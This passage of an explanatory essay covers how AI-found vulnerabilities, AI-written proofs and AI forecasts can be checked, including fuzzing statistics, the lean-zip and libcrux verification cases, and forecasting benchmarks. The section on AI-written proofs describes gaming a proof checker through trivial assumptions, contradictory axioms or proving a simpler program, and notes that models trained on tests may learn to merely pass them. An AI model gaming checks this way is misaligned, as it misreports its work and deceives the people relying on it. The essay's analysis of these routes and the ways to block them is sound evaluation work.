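If each input independently has a probability ε of triggering a flaw, the probability that n inputs all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, use this formula to show that a flaw triggered by one input in 10,000 will escape 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the probability of n clean runs falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. By the rule of three, one can therefore say with 95% confidence after n runs without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

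In April 2026, an AI agent directed 105,823,818 test runs at lean-zip, a file-compression library, and found no memory error in the part its developers had proved correct. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 such errors per 100 million runs. That bound is too low for any single part of the library, because the runs were spread over six parts. If each part received an equal share, the bound for each is about 17 per 100 million. The rule also assumes independent runs, but fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones.

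A bigger problem for security is that the rule describes the inputs a fuzzer tends to produce, and an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. If a program reads a single 64-bit number, a failure rate of 3 in 100 million would leave more than 500 billion numbers that break it, and the attacker needs one. If only one number broke it, 105 million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Amrollahi and colleagues cite a real flaw of this kind in Java's standard binary search, which found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the result. The sum overflowed on very large lists, but the flaw went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested the code on a list that long. Anyone who spotted the overflow in the code could have worked out how long a list had to be to trigger it.

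Böhme's estimate uses more of a fuzzer's results than the absence of crashes. He borrows it from ecologists, who use the species in a sample to estimate how many they have missed. In his version, each test input corresponds to an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes. He argues that the rare species already seen hold almost all the information about those still unseen. If many paths have been seen only once, there are probably others that have not been seen at all. The chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far.

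Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and seen 95 paths exactly once, so the chance was about 8 in 10 million. The chance of a new path is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash, because such a crash would be a new species. The rule of three gives a tighter bound for crashes alone, about 2 in 100 million after 24 hours. The species estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it measures how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to see. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crash.

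The 5,408 are only the paths that this fuzzer could reach from its starting files. Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for those paths. An attacker with a better fuzzer, or one who understands the code well and uses no fuzzer, may reach others. Extrapolation can also be wrong about what the fuzzer itself will reach. Ten minutes into the campaign, the same kind of method predicted that the fuzzer would have run 72% of the library's code by the fifteenth minute. It had run 83%, because the fuzzer builds on its own discoveries and can suddenly reach a new region of the code.

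Flaws that leak information instead of crashing need a different estimate. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) fuzzed a password comparison whose running time reveals something about the password. In the first 3,226 runs, the largest difference in running time was 69 instructions. One of their models predicted a largest difference of about 73 over 20,000 further runs, with a range of 48 to 99, and the observed maximum was 96. At four shorter horizons, the observed maximum was above the model's range. Underestimating the worst case is the most serious error for a defender. They prefer another variant, which tracked the maximum better.

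Any such estimate also goes out of date when the program changes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found.

### Counting the flaws that remain

The number of flaws left in a program matters for policy as well as for the program's owner. In *The Undiscovered*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2015) takes up Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw out of six makes a program noticeably safer, while fixing one out of six thousand achieves almost nothing.

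Geer suggests estimating the number of vulnerabilities in a program the way biologists count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark and release them, and later count the marked frogs in a second catch. If the first catch has 41 frogs and the second has 62, of which 6 are marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. A correction for small samples gives 377. Two separate security reviews of the same program could serve as the two catches. The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch and that the first catch doesn't influence the second.

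AI reviewers are likely to violate both assumptions. Suppose a program has 400 flaws and two independent reviewers each find 100. On average, 25 flaws will be found by both, and the formula gives 100 × 100 / 25 = 400, the correct total. Now suppose the reviewers are AI systems with similar training that find mostly the same easy flaws, so 80 are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 125. Together the reviewers have found 120, so only 5 flaws seem to be left, but there are actually 280.

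Linux maintainers have seen this kind of overlap. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the HAProxy server software, as saying that the kernel's security list now receives duplicate reports every day, in which two people have found the same bug using possibly slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before. By May, Linus Torvalds, who heads the kernel project, was calling the list almost unmanageable because so many people were running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

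A controlled comparison found much less overlap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven AI models 12 components of the Windows kernel, without source code or hints, and counted a flaw only if its proof crashed a fresh machine. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a Windows version nine months newer. Of these, 54 turned up in only one model's results. On average, about three and a half models found each of the other 16, so some flaws are evidently easy for most models. The Linux duplicates probably come mostly from this easy group.

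Geer cites a remedy from a 1993 study of design reviews, which is to sort flaws by difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. This works only if the groups are large enough for several reviewers to find some of the same flaws. In the hardest group, there may be no flaw that two reviewers both found, and then the formula divides by zero.

He also describes a method that needs only one searcher, who removes what each search finds and then searches again. If each search finds the same fraction of what is left, the total is the square of the first count divided by the drop from the first count to the second. In Kim and colleagues' results, their strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, found 51 flaws in the first third of its budget and 22 in the second. The formula gives a total of about 90, which would leave 17, but Sol found 43 more in the last third. The model had not yet reached some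 of the flaws when its finds declined, so the decline did not mean that few were left.

Microsoft's own updates provide a more direct check. Between January and September 2026, they fixed 228 vulnerabilities that had been in the version the models searched, by the paper's count. The seven models together had found 58 of these, or 25%. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities both Microsoft and the models missed.

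The models also often read faulty code without noticing the fault. Counting each model's findings separately, 110 still worked on the newer version. For 77 of these, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six of the other models read the function early on, but only GLM 5.3 reported its flaw, after about ten times as much work. A log showing that an AI system examined every function is therefore weak evidence that the functions are safe.

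### What a proof guarantees

In formal verification, someone writes the specification in mathematical language and then constructs a proof that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A proof checker, a program small enough for experts to examine closely, verifies each step. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent someone from finding a proof for a particular one.

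Finding the proof is the hard part. Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 189 small functions in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Of these, 142 passed their tests. With up to 50 attempts at each proof, the model proved 29 of the 142 correct and proved none wrong. On a harder set of 153 functions, 60 passed their tests and the model proved one correct. The unproved functions may well be correct, and newer models may do better. But these were single functions, and the model was given a specification for each.

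A finished proof leaves three gaps. The specification may be wrong or omit something important. Parts of the program may lie outside the proof. And every proof relies on a trusted base of software and hardware that is assumed to work, such as the compiler and the proof checker. Böhme recalls a 2017 theft of $31 million that exploited such a gap. A protocol on the Ethereum blockchain had a formal proof that it was cryptographically sound, but the thief used a flaw in the code that implemented it.

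Lean-zip, the compression library with the 105 million test runs, shows all three gaps. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved properties of it without human help. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it believed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used several memory-error detectors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on past flaws in similar libraries.

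The agent found no memory flaws in the proved code, but the theorems may be only part of the reason. Lean itself prevents most memory errors, and the agent credited the language's type system. The library's archive parser, which reads ZIP file headers, is also written in Lean but has no theorems, and the agent reported no memory errors in the parser's own code either.

The parser did have a flaw that let an attacker crash the program. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip tool checks the figure first.

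The most serious flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes. If n is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to a small number, like an odometer passing 99999. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too, because the unproved parser passed the size stated in the file to the runtime without checking it. Checking the stated size against the file's actual size would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but not attacks on other Lean programs. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

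The remaining gap is in the specification and led to no known attack. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send others. The theorem would also hold for a program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged, so lean-zip's other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format, are needed to rule that out. The post compares the overall result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a compiler with formal proofs, in which random testing found bugs in the unproved front end and none in the proved optimisation passes.

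### The dispute over libcrux

Unlike lean-zip, which was a demonstration, the cryptographic library libcrux, from the company Cryspen, is in real use. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) explains how Cryspen proved that its code for ML-KEM never aborts unexpectedly and computes the right results. ML-KEM is a method of agreeing on encryption keys that should resist quantum computers. Late in 2025, however, libcrux produced wrong outputs on some platforms without raising an error. The security consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) reported further flaws in February and accused Cryspen of fixing the earlier one without telling the public.

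The consultancy's Nadim Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, eventually listed 13 vulnerabilities that verification had missed in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. He argues that the developers of every verified system prove some things and merely trust others, and that users come to harm when nobody tells them which are which.

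Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week after the first post in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the company always explains what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* listed three.

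Two of the bugs were in the specification. One formula was meant to round a number by adding half the divisor before dividing, but it used a constant copied from a neighbouring formula with a different divisor. As a result, the specification turned 0 into 832, where the official standard requires 0. Another formula left out a conversion step during encryption. The third bug was a lemma, a small supporting theorem, stating that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. A proof checker would have rejected it, but the default build settings accepted the slower proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the checking on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

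The program that users run was correct in all three places, so Bhargavan's claim still holds if "bug" means a wrong output. That is little reassurance, though, because a proof that nobody checked, or one against the wrong specification, can't be the reason the code was right. Symbolic Software sells security services and has a stake in the dispute, but this hardly matters for these three findings, since anyone can redo the arithmetic or read the build settings.

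By April its count had reached 16 vulnerabilities across six projects. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) then examined Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*, the language of its proofs. Hax is part of the trusted base, because if it mistranslates the code, the proofs describe a different program from the one users run.

Trying to verify code can expose vulnerabilities even if it can't guarantee that none are left. Cryspen's slides for an OpenSSL Conference describe how the company's attempt to verify its own code exposed KyberSlash, a timing leak in several widely used implementations by others. Writing a specification and a proof forces someone to examine every step. According to the slides, Cryspen's timing check covers the source code but not leaks that a compiler or processor introduces later.

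### When AI writes the proof

Amrollahi and colleagues want AI coding benchmarks to demand proofs, partly because models trained to pass tests may learn to write code that merely passes them. A proof is much harder to fake than a test result, but a system that has to produce one can still satisfy the checker without giving the user what they wanted. If the code is too complicated, the system can write a simpler version and prove something about that instead. It can also add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or an axiom that contradicts the others, which makes any statement provable. Some proof languages also let the author mark sections as trusted or run arbitrary code during checking.

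Carelessness can have the same result. A developer introduced the false lemma in libcrux in a commit whose message announced the removal of an "admit", an instruction to accept a step without proof. The developer had written a correct lemma for one case and then apparently copied an old bound into the next. An AI system that produces thousands of lemmas has more chances to make such a mistake. If its training rewards accepted proofs, it would also be rewarded for the mistake under the lax settings that hid this one.

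Users can block most of these routes by rerunning every proof from scratch with full checking, listing the axioms it uses, forbidding custom extensions, and writing the main theorem themselves. The tricks mostly bypass the checker's small core, so fixing the surrounding tools would also help. Amrollahi and colleagues mention a benchmark, CLEVER, that also tests whether the model's specification is equivalent to a reference, but this requires someone to have written a correct specification first. Without one, a person has to read the theorems and look for what they leave out. For lean-zip, that meant noticing that the theorems were all true but none covered the archive headers.

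## How can an AI's forecasts be judged, before and after the events?

Anyone can score a forecast with simple arithmetic once the outcome is known, but until then there is no code to run or proof to check. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

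Squaring the error rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding. A forecaster who answers 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90% scores 0.01 if the ceasefire holds and 0.81 if it collapses, for a worse expected score of 0.25. But the exaggerator gets the better score whenever the ceasefire holds, so a single outcome would favour the worse forecaster 70% of the time.

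The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a tournament that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in early 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. Someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.22, but their forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which events were more likely. Someone who gave 40% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't would have been badly calibrated but scored a better 0.18. Moving that person's probabilities further apart would easily correct them, but the same adjustment can't improve forecasts that are all 33%.

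### How many outcomes a comparison needs

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that in January 2026 the best AI systems trailed expert human forecasters by 0.017 Brier points on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The average difference over n questions then has a standard error of 0.15/√n, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the measured gap. For a measured gap of 0.017, the interval excludes zero only when 1.96 × 0.15/√n is below 0.017, which takes about 300 resolved questions.

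Even with 300 questions, a forecaster whose true lead is 0.017 would fail the test half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Passing four times out of five would take about 610 questions. Fewer are needed if the two forecasters mostly agree, since their scores then differ less, and more are needed if the questions depend on each other, as ten questions about the same election do. The calculation also assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions, but on ForecastBench the human experts and the latest AI systems had no questions in common.

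### Have AI systems caught up with the best humans?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 new questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. All forecasters see the price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

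The human experts are 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. To compare them with AI systems that later answered other questions, the benchmark subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For a market question, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14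 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The Institute also warned that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and that its comparison with the 2024 baseline becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus avoids the second problem by having both sides answer the same questions over the same days. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes with a team of the ten best AI bots, which Metaculus selects by their performance on other questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the Pros' probability, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score −15.4.

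| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes zero |

The spring figures come from a Metaculus analysis, and the summer ones from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.3 means 0.3% less. In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average was nearly even. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so only the best bots nearly tied the Pros.

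AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such placings closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head tests. A Cup has only about fifty questions, far fewer than the calculation above shows are needed.

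None of this shows whether AI systems will surpass human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. A tie between bots and Pros fits that prediction, but it is equally consistent with AI systems still improving and only now reaching the human level.

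### What the critics' objections leave standing

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* a week after the parity claim. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in disputing that claim. It objects that the Institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. It cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

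This is a good reason to doubt the exact ranking on ForecastBench. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI has come close to expert humans, because the Metaculus Pros made fresh forecasts in 2026, saw each other's answers and could discuss them. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead as supporting evidence in July, but the spring and summer results have since removed most of that lead. The superforecasters worked alone, but they had the advantage of being scored as a group. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares AI systems with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A new superforecaster round, planned for autumn 2026, would give better evidence, but its results do not appear to be out yet.

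Good Judgment also criticises the questions. The Institute considers market questions a better test of judgement about one-off events, yet its own examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Sports databases and temperature records give forecasters a good start on those. The Metaculus results weakly support this criticism. In the spring, the bots beat the Pros on questions that asked for a number (+3.5) but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The evidence still supports parity, but only on questions that resolve within months and mostly have plenty of data behind them.

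Another complaint is that with enough entries, one will beat the humans by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters raised this themselves. In March 2026, for example, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By April, as more questions resolved, three of the models had fallen below them, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. But by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, and luck is a less plausible explanation for so many.

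### Forecasting better than the price

The objection that matters most for how people use AI forecasts is that they may not improve on the market price, which every ForecastBench entrant sees. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. 442 of the entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple testing.

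The count of 442 is somewhat harsh because the benchmark compares entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the entrants saw. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, about three quarters, also did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

Dominus also reports an experiment in which the Institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Converted from the benchmark's scale to Brier scores, their results were about 0.235 without the price, little better than answering 50% every time, and 0.102 with it. Copying the price would have scored 0.085. These models lack the search tools that outside entrants can use, so the figures understate what a full forecasting system can do without the price. Still, much of a good score can come from the price given in the prompt.

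Two entries came close to beating the price. Cassi's system was better by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median by 0.017, and each would pass a test run on it alone. Dominus defends testing them alone on the grounds that other people had named both before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out for a high rank on the same leaderboard that may have been partly luck.

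Good Judgment suspects that the AI systems mostly copy market prices, and points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will agree with the market on nearly settled questions. The superforecasters saw the prices too. Cassi openly compares its forecast with the price and has a model review large disagreements, which Bastani and colleagues credit with an improvement of nearly 0.01.

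Traders who use AI have reported large profits. A Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. These reports are compatible with Dominus, partly because successful traders get more coverage than those who lose money. A trader can also choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores an entrant on every question. A ministry that wants a forecast on a question with an active market therefore gains little by asking an AI system as well. The system would be most useful on questions with no market, where there is also less evidence that it is accurate.

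### Answers that leak into backtests

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test systems on past events instead. In such a backtest, they try to give the system only information from before the event, then compare its forecast with the known result. The test is unreliable if the system has access to the outcome. Its training data may include reports of the event, or a search engine may return an article that was updated afterwards but still shows its original date.

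A little leakage is enough to make a system falsely appear to have reached parity. If its Brier score without leakage is 0.102, search results that reveal the answer to one question in six would improve the score by 0.017, the entire gap from January. Fewer leaks would be enough if they affected questions the system would otherwise have got badly wrong.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote test questions from news articles and noticed that most would resolve Yes, because articles tend to report things that happened. A system that leaned towards Yes would have scored well without foresight, so they had a language model alter details such as names in the questions.

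Developers can reduce leakage by testing a model only on events after its training ended and by restricting its searches to a frozen archive. The Financial Times tried to control for leakage when it backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market but relied on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, whose forecast of a September 2025 rate cut stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But this is only one outcome, and an overconfident forecaster would have done just as well on it.

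Backtests are still useful for comparing versions of a system, if leakage affects each version equally. They are much weaker evidence that a system matches human forecasters who could not have known the answers. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about future events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that this removes the risk that models saw the answers in training.

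### Checks that don't wait for the event

Some errors in a forecast are visible as soon as it is made. If a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one number is wrong. A trader could exploit this by selling the system a ticket on each party for 60 cents, each paying $1 if that party wins. The system would pay $1.20 and get back at most $1, so the trader would gain at least 20 cents whoever won. This kind of guaranteed profit is called arbitrage, and Paleka and colleagues use it to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

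In their version, the trader bets against a simulated market that offers the forecaster's probabilities as prices. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and, asked separately, gives its opposite probability b, the trader's guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)). The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the threshold at which they count a check as failed. For 89% and 1%, the total is also off by ten percentage points, but the profit is about 0.057, because a small error in probability near certainty can be a large error in odds.

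They apply the same idea to ten rules of probability. One requires that the chance of both P and Q equal the chance of P times the chance of Q given P. They tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions whose answers were already known, and compared each model's rate of inconsistency with its Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy. Inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about P and Q, but for others inconsistency predicted accuracy poorly.

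This may be partly because some rules are too easy to satisfy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten, but fails the rule about P and Q because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Passing all ten wouldn't show that a forecaster is accurate either. Someone who wrongly believes that a government is about to fall, and reasons correctly from that belief, will make consistent but inaccurate forecasts.

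The researchers built a system that adjusted its forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules it had adjusted for, but not with other rules, and they were no more accurate. Consistency seems to accompany good forecasting, but a developer can produce it without improving the underlying skill, so it would lose much of its value as a check if training rewarded it directly. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Anyone can measure consistency on these now and, once the questions resolve, test whether it is also linked to accuracy over several years.

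Other methods use agreement between forecasters in place of an outcome. In reciprocal scoring, two panels work separately on the same question, and each also predicts the other's median forecast. Each panel earns a reward based on how close its prediction comes. Since neither panel can see the other's work, each can usually best predict what another careful panel will conclude by working through the question carefully.

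Peer prediction rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report. Suppose two analysts separately study a case and each reports "likely" or "unlikely". The organiser knows from past cases that when one reports "likely", the other does so 60% of the time, and that when one reports "unlikely", the other reports "likely" 20% of the time. The organiser turns each report into the matching forecast of the other analyst's report and gives it a Brier score, where lower is better. If the other analyst is honest, an analyst who thinks the event likely can expect a score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for reporting the opposite. But if both agree to report "unlikely" every time, each scores 0.04, which is better than they can expect from honest reporting.

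AI systems make this weakness worse, because models that share blind spots can agree without colluding. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%, so both would have scored almost perfectly under reciprocal scoring. Such systems may build on the same few leading models and read the same websites, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A human superforecaster's answer of 5–10% is stronger evidence, unless she relied on the same sources.

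### Forecasts a decade out

Almost all of the AI systems' record comes from questions that resolve within months. Among humans, skill carries over to longer horizons, at least up to a point, though accuracy declines with distance. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years, but it covers only humans. The ideal experiment for AI would remove everything a model knows about recent decades and have it forecast them, but knowledge of what happened could very easily leak into such a backtest.

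Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust slightly, which fails when the pace is changing. Some experts reply that these underestimates are a single mistake, because AI capabilities rise together. If so, a hundred questions about AI progress test a forecaster little better than a few would, and the same applies to any set of long-range questions that depend on one trend.

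Alexander also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was too unlike the ones on which such systems had proved themselves, and did not give up hope. The systems had no record on comparable questions, so he could not use scores to show whether his decision was justified or wishful thinking.

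Early results on a ten-year question are only weak evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years and another gives it 20%. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chances are about 6.7% and 2.2%. A first year without the event was therefore 93% likely under the first forecast and 98% likely under the second, which favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.05. After five years without the event, the factor is 1.26. By then newer models will almost certainly have replaced the system that made the forecast, and the result will be evidence about them only to the extent that they reason in the same way.

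## Can strategic questions be turned into forecasts that can be scored?

Alexander asked the two systems only to estimate whether a treaty would happen. A government also wants to know whether it should sign, and no later event can answer that. Forecasts can still help if someone replaces that question with ones that later events can answer. For example, a government might ask whether it should require outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. The audit figures below are invented.

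### Writing a question that resolves

Someone has to choose an outcome measure, such as whether an AI system causes an incident with more than $100 million in damage. That measure leaves out what the audits cost, how long they delay useful products, and whether they drive small developers out of business. The government could combine everything in one index, but then it would have to decide how many months of delay one avoided incident is worth. Choosing a measure is a value judgement that forecasters can't make on the government's behalf.

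The question also needs an end date. Audit rules take a year or two to have much effect, so an early date would miss most of the benefit. A late date postpones the score and gives unrelated events more time to affect the result. The end of 2030 is a compromise that leaves out every later incident.

Next, the question needs a resolution source that everyone will accept, such as a public register of incidents. But the mandate may change which incidents get reported. Suppose that without audits there are 20 small incidents and developers report 10 of them, while with audits there are 12 and developers report 11. The register would show more incidents under the mandate even though fewer happened. Incidents above a $100 million threshold are harder to hide, but they are so rare that counting them would reveal little about modest improvements.

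Forecasters can now make a conditional forecast for each option, assuming that the government takes it. One forecast gives the probability that the register will list such an incident by the end of 2030 if a law requiring outside audits is in force by the end of 2027. The other gives the probability if there is no such law. The government will take only one option, so only one forecast will ever be scored, and no outcome can test the difference between the two, which is what the government wanted to know.

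Breaking a strategic question into parts gives forecasters more predictions that can be scored. For example, audits may stop a dangerous flaw only if auditors can examine the model before release, they find a flaw that the developer missed, and the developer then fixes it. If the chances are 80%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the chance that audits stop the flaw is 24%. Several of these predictions could be scored within a year, some of them using audits that developers accept voluntarily. But errors compound, so overestimating each chance by ten percentage points would give 38% instead of 24%. The list may also omit something important, such as developers taking more care because they expect an audit, and good scores on the listed parts wouldn't reveal the omission.

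### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that people should bet on conditional forecasts. A decision market has one prediction market for each option, and the prices guide the choice. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, explains how a conditional bet works, using the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. One person bets $9 against another's $1 that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law. If the treaty doesn't become law, both get their money back, so they only need to think about what happens if it does.

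Ordinary contracts can produce the same estimate, as Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows with the example of a troop movement and a war. For audits, one contract would pay $1 if the government adopts the mandate, and another would pay $1 if the government adopts the mandate and an incident follows. If the first costs 31 cents and the second 5 cents, traders put the risk of an incident under the mandate at 5/31, or about 16%.

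Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision market. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters decide what they want, elected representatives oversee how it is measured, and speculators bet on which policies would achieve it. The proposal treats the choice of measure as a value judgement and leaves it to voters. Betting is attractive mainly because anyone who knows better than the current price can profit by correcting it.

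Some cryptocurrency projects are a natural place to try this because their token's price is a ready-made measure. Even there, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways a proposer can raise the price for adoption without adding as much value for token holders. The remedies it describes still need human reviewers.

### How accurate forecasts can favour the wrong option

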